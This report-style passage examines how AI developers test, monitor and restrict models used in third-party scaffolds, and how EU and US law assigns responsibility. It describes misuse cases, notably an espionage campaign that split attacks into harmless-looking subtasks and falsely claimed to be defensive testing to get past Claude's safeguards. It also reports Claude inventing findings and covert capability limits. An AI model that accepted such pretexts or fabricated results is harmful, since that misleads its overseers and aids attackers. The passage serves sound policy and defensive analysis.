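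Anthropic has moved furthest from numerical standards. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying which tests will support it. Anthropic also promises "significant effort" in investigating the case that a model is risky. Its regular risk reports cover every model it has publicly released, so it can consider new scaffolds when it writes them, but the policy does not require it to rerun old tests with those scaffolds.

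OpenAI is the most explicit about the limits of a test. Its 2025 framework calls a single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and says the company monitors the field for better techniques. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's Code of Practice, adds that the company has treated some models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they did. OpenAI applied that principle in August 2026 to Astra, then an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This approach leaves a margin without setting a number, because protections apply sooner when the evidence of safety is weaker.

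In addition to a critical level, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold to warn it that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Its tests are meant to cover the "systems that will likely be produced with the model", including those that others may build. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the company's own document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes parts of the latest update but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

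Meta replaced its earlier framework in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version keeps a phrase about accounting for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem". Read literally, this covers AutoGPT or DeepSeek Harness once they exist, but not successors that haven't been built yet.

Meta leaves some margin by using an easy test to trigger a harder one. It gives a model simple hacking exercises and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and withholds the release until it has run more realistic tests. If every exercise were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on about 13 per cent of attempts (1 − 0.25^(1/10)) would on average solve 75 per cent of the exercises. That is close to the 10 per cent in Anthropic's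 old rule. If the model kept failing the same exercises, it would need a higher average success rate per attempt to reach 75 per cent.

These commitments share the weakness that they clearly require another assessment mostly for changes the developer makes itself, such as releasing a new version, adding a tool or publishing the weights. They don't clearly require one when an outsider builds a new scaffold for an old model. Meta might treat such a scaffold as a change in circumstances, and OpenAI might notice it while monitoring the field, but each company would have to decide that it mattered.

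### How an outside assessment scored them

In December 2025 SaferAI published a detailed comparison of such promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 on a criterion if it does not mention it, 50 if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 if it meets the highest standard. One researcher gave each initial score and two others reviewed it.

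Three of the criteria bear directly on scaffolds:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match likely attackers | OpenAI 90, Anthropic 75, Microsoft 75 | Five companies at 0 |
| Says how often it will test | Anthropic 100, Naver 90 | Seven at 10 or below |
| Describes how post-training enhancements affect its assessments | Anthropic 50, Microsoft 50 | Seven at 10 or below |

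The companies did worst on the third criterion, where none scored above 50. Anthropic earned its score by accounting for widely accessible enhancements. Microsoft had promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to assess progress in enhancements, "including fine-tuning and tooling". That promise is the closest the assessment comes to a rule for retesting a model because scaffolds have improved. Ten of the 12 companies also scored 10 or below on monitoring changes outside their own models, such as a fall in the cost of elicitation.

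Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the scores were low partly because companies had not made promises that their competitors had already made.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also scored whether a process exists, not how well it works. Some of the results are out of date. Anthropic received 100 for test frequency because its policy then specified both a time interval and an increase in compute. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and the current version keeps only a schedule for risk reports. Meta's new framework covers scaffolds in much more detail than the old one, so Meta might now score higher.

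### Objections to margins

Nobody knows how large a margin should be. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and a rule to spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation, giving as one reason that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to support a precise buffer. The record of forecasts and the wide spread of scaffold effects support that judgement. But a developer that leaves out the margin has in effect set it to zero, which is almost certainly too low on tasks where scaffold effects vary a lot. It could start with a rough figure, measure six months after each release how far the best public scaffold beats its own pre-release score, and use those differences to set the next margin. If it published the figure, outsiders could also see when it lowered its standard.

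Others object that a wide margin restricts harmless models. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that the level of self-copying ability it had set as a threshold in its 2023 rule did not call for stronger protections, and that reaching it should prompt further tests instead. Halting a release over that threshold would have brought little benefit.

The burden of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. At Google DeepMind, an alert leads first to closer analysis, and the company can move the threshold if the model is far from dangerous. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both hacking and biology, and it released them with additional safeguards. If protections impose a burden *c* and would prevent harm *h*, and the chance that scaffolds push the model past the danger level is *p*, then protections are worthwhile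 when *ph* > *c*. If the harm is 50 times the burden, any chance above 2 per cent is enough. A sensible margin can therefore be wider than any gain the developer expects. The argument is harder to apply to open weights, where the only reliable protection may be to withhold them, and a false alarm then deprives honest users of the whole model.

Time is the most practical difficulty. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them, so it changed the interval to six months. METR, which specialises in this work, could not complete a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds while assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Companies have responded by screening models with automated tests and saving slower tests, such as laboratory studies or work with outside experts, for models near a threshold. Public scaffolds suit the automated stage because a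 developer can install them once and run each new model in them.

Less testing also calls for a wider margin. If the developer in the earlier example had time for only 25 tasks and the model solved the same 42 per cent, the upper end of the interval would rise from 50.1 to about 58, and an allowance of 2 points would be enough to trigger protections. A company short of time can still release the model on schedule, but it should add the protections that a longer test might have shown to be unnecessary.

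## What developers do after release: tracking use and limiting it

After releasing a hosted model, a developer can still watch how customers use it and restrict what it does for them. The developer can do both no matter who wrote the scaffold, because every request goes through its service. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither with downloaded copies, so it relies mostly on what other people publish.

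### What a hosted developer can see

A model keeps nothing between calls, so each request typically contains the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The developer also knows which account sent the request, when it arrived and the name the client program sent.

These details often identify the scaffold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek searched requests to its own service for text that marked users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent kit or the open-source scaffold OpenCode. According to the report, DeepSeek then secretly passed some of those requests to Claude to collect training data.

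A developer might first notice a new scaffold when the same unfamiliar instructions and tools appear in many accounts within a few days. The timing of calls is another clue, since a person pauses to read and type, while a loop sends its next request as soon as a tool finishes. To learn how much the scaffold adds, the developer would also have to see whether the model now finishes tasks it used to fail, or get a copy of the scaffold and test it.

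*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each attacker's risk from 0 to 100. About 80 per cent had misused Claude Code, but the choice of interface did not predict the score, and the number of attack techniques predicted it only weakly (*r* = 0.27). One group with the maximum score used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. The group differed in its scaffold, which chained the techniques together with little human help. Anthropic is now developing signals for this kind of automation, which the standard catalogue of attack techniques leaves out. The study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so others may behave differently.

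Attacks are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms for each attack it catches. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is an attack, and that a monitor flags 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions. In 10 million sessions, it would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless sessions, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct.

Looking at many requests together can separate the two better, but the developer has to store them. The technology site VKTR reports that Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, partly to find attacks that unfold over several requests.

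### What a hosted developer cannot see

When an operation uses several companies' models, each developer sees only its own part. Anthropic found a network of fraudulent dating apps in which Claude wrote the conversations, another company's model suggested short replies and a third model produced pictures. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, which could then look for their own parts of the operation.

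Work spread over several accounts can look harmless until the developer links the accounts. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Stolen access keys are a further problem because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner.

The developer also can't see what happens on the user's machine unless the scaffold sends it back. A tool request shows what the model asked for, but not whether the scaffold carried it out or what a person did with the result. Some of a scaffold's most useful code may never appear in a request. For example, if a scaffold collects 100 answers and runs a test on the user's computer to pick the best, the developer sees 100 similar requests but not the test.

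### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group is the one with the maximum risk score in the study of banned accounts.

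The group had built its own framework around Claude Code. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to Claude sub-agents and tracked progress over several days. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security companies doing defensive tests. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

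Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, a sign that it was analysing stolen material and not just answering questions. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, the automated filters for harmful requests, and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

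Monitoring stopped the group's use of Claude, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

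The bans took away the group's access to Claude but not its framework, which it could presumably adapt to another model.

### Similar cases in 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. It adds that publicly available attack frameworks now give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding. Four of its cases show the range:

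| Attacker | Scaffold | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Automated workflows built on Claude Code skills, which a person edited when necessary | More than 20 organisations |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | A lead agent with many sub-agents and a memory that lasted between sessions | About 50 organisations |
| One French-speaking activist | A framework for managing sub-agents, run on stolen keys | European political parties, media and think tanks |
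| Russian-speaking criminal operation | An open-source platform for security testing | About 30 AI companies in four days |

Anthropic says it disrupted all these operations. The activist's campaign had run for a month on stolen keys, so Anthropic did not detect this one immediately either.

None of the hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic says their safeguards greatly reduce harmful use. But few attackers had much opportunity to try either model, because Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months that the cases cover, and only vetted organisations could use Mythos.

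### Indirect signs of open-weight use

The developer of an open-weight model can look for public evidence of what people build with it. Code repositories show which scaffolds support the model and which are gaining attention. Leaderboards show the best published scores outsiders have achieved with the model, which the developer can compare with its own pre-release results. Security companies' incident reports sometimes identify the model used in an attack.

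All of these signals miss private scaffolds. Public leaderboards mostly measure ordinary work, and teams may tune their scaffolds to the test. Incident reports appear after the harm and can be vague, as with the "open-source AI agents" behind the attack on Taiwan's government.

Surveys of deployed agents, such as the 2025 AI Agent Index, give a broader picture. But nearly all the products in that index depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so it provides little information about open-weight models. It also goes out of date quickly, since several of the most popular scaffolds of 2026 spread within weeks.

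A developer that also hosts its open-weight model can study the scaffolds its customers use. DeepSeek, for example, can study much of the use of its own scaffold. Hosted use is a biased sample, though, because people with something to hide have the most reason to run the model privately.

### Identity checks and trusted access

With trusted access, a developer keeps strict safeguards for most customers and relaxes them for those it has verified. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack for a published software flaw. For verified defenders, it will write one so they can check that a repair works. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, can also help authorised testers attack a live system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less rather than to be more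 skilled, so the same scaffold could do quite different things at each level.

OpenAI requires individual members of the programme, now called Daybreak, to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Approval covers particular accounts and projects. Each request through OpenAI's main developer interface must also specify the relaxed safeguards, or the standard ones apply. A third-party scaffold therefore gets the relaxed safeguards only if an approved customer sets it up.

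An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not what that person intends or who else may obtain the key. Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process and revoked the affected accounts' access, and their owners had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. The programme is also unavailable in some regions.

A developer that can't verify users' identities may have to apply a restriction to everyone. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch. Techzine reports that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, access to Mythos 5 later resumed for a set of US organisations. Anthropic now asks some customers to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and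 bans those who don't.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model to a small group first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the first users were launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also used the time to study the model's offensive abilities and design safeguards.

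For scaffolds, the main benefit of a staged release is that the developer can observe real use while it can still change the terms of the wider release. But a couple of hundred vetted organisations will try fewer designs than the many thousands of people who can use a public model, and they have little reason to build the scaffolds a criminal would want. A staged release can therefore miss the most dangerous combination of model and scaffold.

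Restricted models also attract thieves. The criminal operation that attacked about 30 AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the operation tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Smaller defenders have to wait for access while large companies use the model.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the service sends certain requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. These include some about hacking, biology and chemistry, and some attempts at distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output.

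Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems check for risky requests and harmful outputs. When one of them finds a match, the service switches to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5 for biology. These checks apply whatever scaffold the customer uses, including one built after Anthropic tested the model. On the requests they catch, a scaffold can improve only the weaker model.

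The check can still miss a harmful task if each step looks harmless. VKTR reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the safeguards and found none, but Anthropic concedes it probably can't completely prevent such a bypass.

Some evidence suggests that the safeguards deter people from targeting Fable, but that the effort then moves to other models. Anthropic says researchers at Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they judged the protections there to be weaker.

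The main drawback is wrongly flagged requests. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 95 per cent of sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to Anthropic's early data. The share differed greatly between users, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August it cut the number of biology requests switched to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, mostly for health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched, so Fable was not usable for professional biology research.

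Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, announced a similar change for security work. The new version is allowed to look for software flaws but not to write attacks that exploit them. Claude Code users should see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session.

Hidden limits are worse for builders than visible ones. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". If a company limits a model without telling users, a builder may blame the scaffold for the worse performance and waste days trying to repair it. A safety researcher might also underestimate what the model can do.

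### Rate limits, terms of use and secrecy

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. It slows repeated attempts, which were the cheapest way to improve the hacking agent that Wei and colleagues tested. But a limit on each account does little against an organisation with thousands of accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba's distillation campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, so a limit low enough to stop it would also stop many legitimate agents.

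Terms of use give a developer clear grounds for closing an account. All 832 accounts in the study of banned hackers had broken Anthropic's usage policy. The terms may also deter companies that have a reputation to protect, but they won't stop someone who is already committing a crime. Enforcing the terms depends on monitoring that detects violations.

Some developers keep their native scaffolds secret, which forces competitors and attackers to develop their own. This protection is weak, as the Claude Code leak and the rapid copying of other products showed, and outside scaffolds sometimes perform better than the native one anyway. Secrecy also makes it harder for independent testers to examine the full product customers use.

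A developer that hosts its model has firmer control over the model's hidden reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, new users of Anthropic's developer service can't edit earlier parts of a conversation and still keep Claude's reasoning from those turns. Anthropic made the change to prevent distillation, and expects it to affect a few customers' own integrations once it covers everyone. A scaffold that shortens old tool results might lose that reasoning. The loss could hurt performance a great deal on some tasks, since preserving the reasoning was one of the two changes that greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

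### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted third-party scaffolds directly. Many people had been running OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which costs a flat monthly fee. The company then changed its plans several times:

| Date | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|
| 4 April | Subscriptions no longer cover OpenClaw, and other third-party scaffolds will follow |
| May | Subscribers will get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for third-party and automated use, starting on 15 June |
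| 15 June | The May plan is on hold, and third-party use still counts towards ordinary subscription limits |
| 7 October | Some plans gain monthly credits for the developer service, with no change to subscription limits |

Anthropic's stated reasons were cost and capacity. VentureBeat (2026) reports that some subscribers paying $20 to $200 a month used tokens worth hundreds or thousands of dollars more than they paid. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said third-party tools were "really hard for us to do sustainably" because they made poor use of the cache.

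Caching can greatly reduce the price of a job. At Fable 5.1's prices, a job the size of the space-station tracker described earlier, about 20 million tokens, would cost about $27 if 95 per cent of the input came from the cache, and about $210 with no caching. These figures reflect Anthropic's prices, not its own costs, and leave out any charge for storing text in the cache. Even so, the gap shows why a flat fee might cover a scaffold that caches most of its input but not one that doesn't.

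None of these reasons concerns safety, and the restriction would have made a poor safety measure. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that customers could still run Claude in outside scaffolds if they paid by use. The same combinations of model and scaffold therefore remained available. The higher price may have discouraged some misuse by making repeated attempts more expensive, but it discouraged honest experiments too.

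The restriction also gave Claude Code an advantage over its rivals. The Next Web (2026) reports that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, and that OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, two months earlier. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told heavy users to expect a major cost increase from the May plan. Anthropic's capacity problem seems to have been real, but a company that sells both a model and a scaffold can solve it in a way that favours its own scaffold.

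A small builder could still reasonably be unsure what Anthropic's current rules allow. Anthropic's terms for Claude Code forbid third-party developers from offering a Claude login in their applications or routing users' requests through subscriptions. However, the June update in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits.

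### When to test an old model again

Monitoring is most useful if it can lead to a new test. A developer should retest a released model when an outside scaffold clearly beats the best pre-release result, or when customers use the model for something it had failed to do in tests. A new kind of tool or a large fall in the cost of each attempt could also justify retesting. Regular tests would catch changes that nobody had noticed.

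The developer could set a numerical trigger based on its safety margin. Suppose that its model scored 42 out of 100 before release, and that it allowed for later scaffolds to add up to 15 points. Each month, it could run the leading public scaffolds on the same tasks and order a full assessment if any scored 50 or more, since a gain of 8 points is just over half of the allowance. With 100 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a scaffold that adds nothing would reach the trigger about one time in eight. The developer should rerun the tests to confirm a high score before acting on it, although a false alarm would only lead to some extra testing.

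No major developer appears to have published a rule like this. The closest examples are Microsoft's re-evaluations every six months and OpenAI's promise to reassess models as needed for new elicitation methods.

There also seems to be no published case of a developer repeating its tests for dangerous abilities because of an outsider's scaffold. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic reported that it had improved its detection, but did not report retesting the model. OpenAI published new ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but that benchmark uses puzzle games and does not test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to retest, because the model's official score was low.

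### The costs of watching and limiting

Closer monitoring reduces users' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that data kept for safety monitoring could also become visible to governments. Identity checks add to the personal data that developers hold. Techzine notes that Anthropic may store a scan of a customer's identity document, a photo or video, and facial measurements.

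Anthropic has designed a compromise for large customers. Their data stays in cloud storage that they control, automated systems scan for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic began phasing in the system in autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention, which makes slow attacks through their accounts harder to find.

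The limits also differ in how well they target harm. Request routing and trusted access restrict particular kinds of work, whichever scaffold a customer uses. The subscription restriction applied to third-party scaffolds as a group, including those that posed no unusual risk. It also made builders' costs depend on rules that changed three times in about ten weeks.

Builders who lose affordable access can move elsewhere. In VentureBeat, one said the May plan had made him more optimistic about OpenAI. Others may run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer can monitor what they build.

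## Who the law holds responsible for a modified system

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, but the EU, California and New York legally require some of them from developers of the largest models, which they identify by training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so the builder rarely takes on a model developer's duties, however much the scaffold adds to the model, and most of the responsibility stays with the model's original developer.

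### The EU's one-third threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's *provider* is whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. The provider of a general-purpose model normally has to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*. The provider must then also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

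The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat them as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

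Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so that a third is 10²⁵. Four outsiders then modify it:

| Modification | Training compute | Share of original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large further training run | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning at the upper end of the usual range | 3 × 10²³ | 1% | No |
| Light fine-tuning to remove refusals | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.01% | No |
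| A scaffold | 0 | 0% | No |

The outsider with the 40 per cent fine-tuning run takes on the duties for a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission, although the new documentation need only cover the modification. The scaffold's builder has none of these duties. Yet most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. For this model, a fivefold increase means another 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 12 times the amount that makes a fine-tuner a provider. The conversion is rough, especially for agents, but it shows that a modification can add much more ability than the compute it uses would suggest.

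A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, that is 11 per cent of the original compute. Someone who fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore be a provider if the developer kept the original compute secret, but not if the developer published it.

It is less obvious how to count the computation that automated search uses to improve a scaffold. For models with systemic risk, the Commission's general rule includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as compute for generating private training data. Even if a regulator applied this rule to a search, the total would be tiny. A Meta-Harness run that tries 60 scaffolds, with 10 million tokens of records for each, involves about 600 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per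 token, a model with a trillion parameters would use 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the lower threshold. Reprocessing the context could multiply that several times, but the total would still be far below the threshold.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an upstream developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but the largest gains from scaffolds are also hard to foresee and require no training. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and says its approach may change as technology does.

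The guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could decide that a modification below the one-third threshold had changed a model significantly. That would be hard to argue for a scaffold, because the Act distinguishes a model from a system built on it, and a scaffold doesn't change the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

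In one unusual case, the Commission treats a scaffold builder as a model's provider even if the builder trained nothing. This happens when the upstream developer has clearly excluded the model from the EU market, and the builder builds the model into a system and supplies that system in the EU.

### Duties that don't depend on compute

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and a scaffold with a model running in it will usually count as one. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants would be the provider of a high-risk system. Someone who adapted a general agent for that purpose would also be a provider, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with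 that year's changes marked. The general agent's maker would have to give the new provider documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

A scaffold marketed for general use may also be high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidance from May. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended. The law firm Paul, Weiss includes agentic platforms among the affected systems and says the test is based on substance, not presentation. A disclaimer may therefore not be enough if it contradicts the rest of a company's marketing.

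These duties depend on what a system is for, not how capable it is. A scaffold that makes a model much better at breaking into computer networks isn't meant for hiring or education, so it probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Hacking is one of the main abilities that developers test for before release, yet a builder who greatly improves a model's hacking ability may have no duty to test anything. Criminal law can punish someone who uses the scaffold in an attack, but usually only afterward.

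Volunteers have further exemptions. The Act's market rules cover only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they are free of charge. The Act leaves out systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the necessary information and help, but people who publish free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement.

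The transparency rules are the most likely to affect an ordinary agent. Mayer Brown reports that, under guidelines adopted in July 2026, an agent likely to deal with people must disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. This disclosure helps the people the agent contacts, but the requirement doesn't make anyone find out what the agent can do.

### What the EU asks of upstream developers

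Because scaffold builders have so few duties, the upstream developer's duties regarding scaffolds matter a great deal. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess risks from the model's use as well as its development, and the Commission expects the provider to keep doing so throughout the model's life. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, gives the details.

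Developers that sign this chapter agree to elicit a model's capabilities in testing at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The tests should also match how people are likely to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools they already use with similar models. The tests may therefore need to include popular third-party scaffolds.

The chapter also calls for a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and improvements after the assessment. Once the model is on the market, the developer must keep gathering evidence about it, and the code suggests watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. If the developer has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, it must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A material change in how people build the model into systems can be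 such a reason. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months.

On paper, this goes further than the companies' own frameworks, because a developer may have to reassess an old model on account of an outsider's scaffold. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

Signing the code makes it easier to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the code and may take that into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements and may receive more requests for information. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

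Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### California and New York

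California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Adding a scaffold does not count as one of these modifications, because the law counts the computing power used in training and a scaffold adds none.

The law is less clear about fine-tuners. If the compute total includes another company's original training run, a small amount of fine-tuning could produce a model above the threshold, and the fine-tuner might count as its developer. If the total includes only the fine-tuner's own compute, hardly any outsider would qualify. A scaffold builder does no training, so it is very unlikely to be covered on either reading.

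Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. These duties concern the developer's own releases, and they don't clearly require a new report when an outsider's scaffold makes an existing model more capable.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. A regulator might learn of a dangerous scaffold through one of these reports, but only after something had gone wrong.

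In early December 2026, the main rules stand as follows:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| EU duties for model providers | Apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | Providers have until August 2027 to comply |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Apply from December 2027 |
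| EU duties for high-risk safety components in products | Apply from August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk rules are the most likely to give a scaffold builder substantial duties, but they won't apply for at least a year. Until then, a builder in Europe mainly has to consider the transparency rules and the Act's bans.

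### Three ways to assign responsibility

Williams and colleagues consider three approaches for the EU and the UK, which governments could combine.

A government could regulate downstream developers directly. It might require them to register, document their changes, test the modified model, add safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the upstream developer, and well-meaning builders would know what they had to do. But there are thousands of builders, and compliance would burden small ones most. Many also lack the information or access they would need to assess the underlying model. Exempting builders below a certain level of compute or number of employees would spare most of them, but it would also exempt a hobbyist who wrote the most dangerous scaffold.

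Alternatively, a government could make upstream developers reduce the risk from modifications. Developers might have to test likely modifications, vet customers, watch for misuse, restrict fine-tuning or leave a wider safety margin. This approach involves only a few well-resourced companies, which already do some of these things. However, the regulator might be unable to act against the person who made the modification. A company could also evade a restriction on its own training by having a subsidiary do the training. Developers might respond by banning harmless modifications or collecting more data about their customers. Many of the measures don't work for open-weight models, and no developer can anticipate every modification.

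The remaining approach relies on liability law and voluntary guidance instead of new regulation. Liability law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, so it can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee. Guidance is quicker to introduce than legislation, and courts may use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. But an injured person may struggle to prove that a developer was careless or that a modification caused the harm. Contracts between upstream and downstream developers can also determine which of them pays. Small builders may ignore guidance, and a volunteer may be unable to pay damages.

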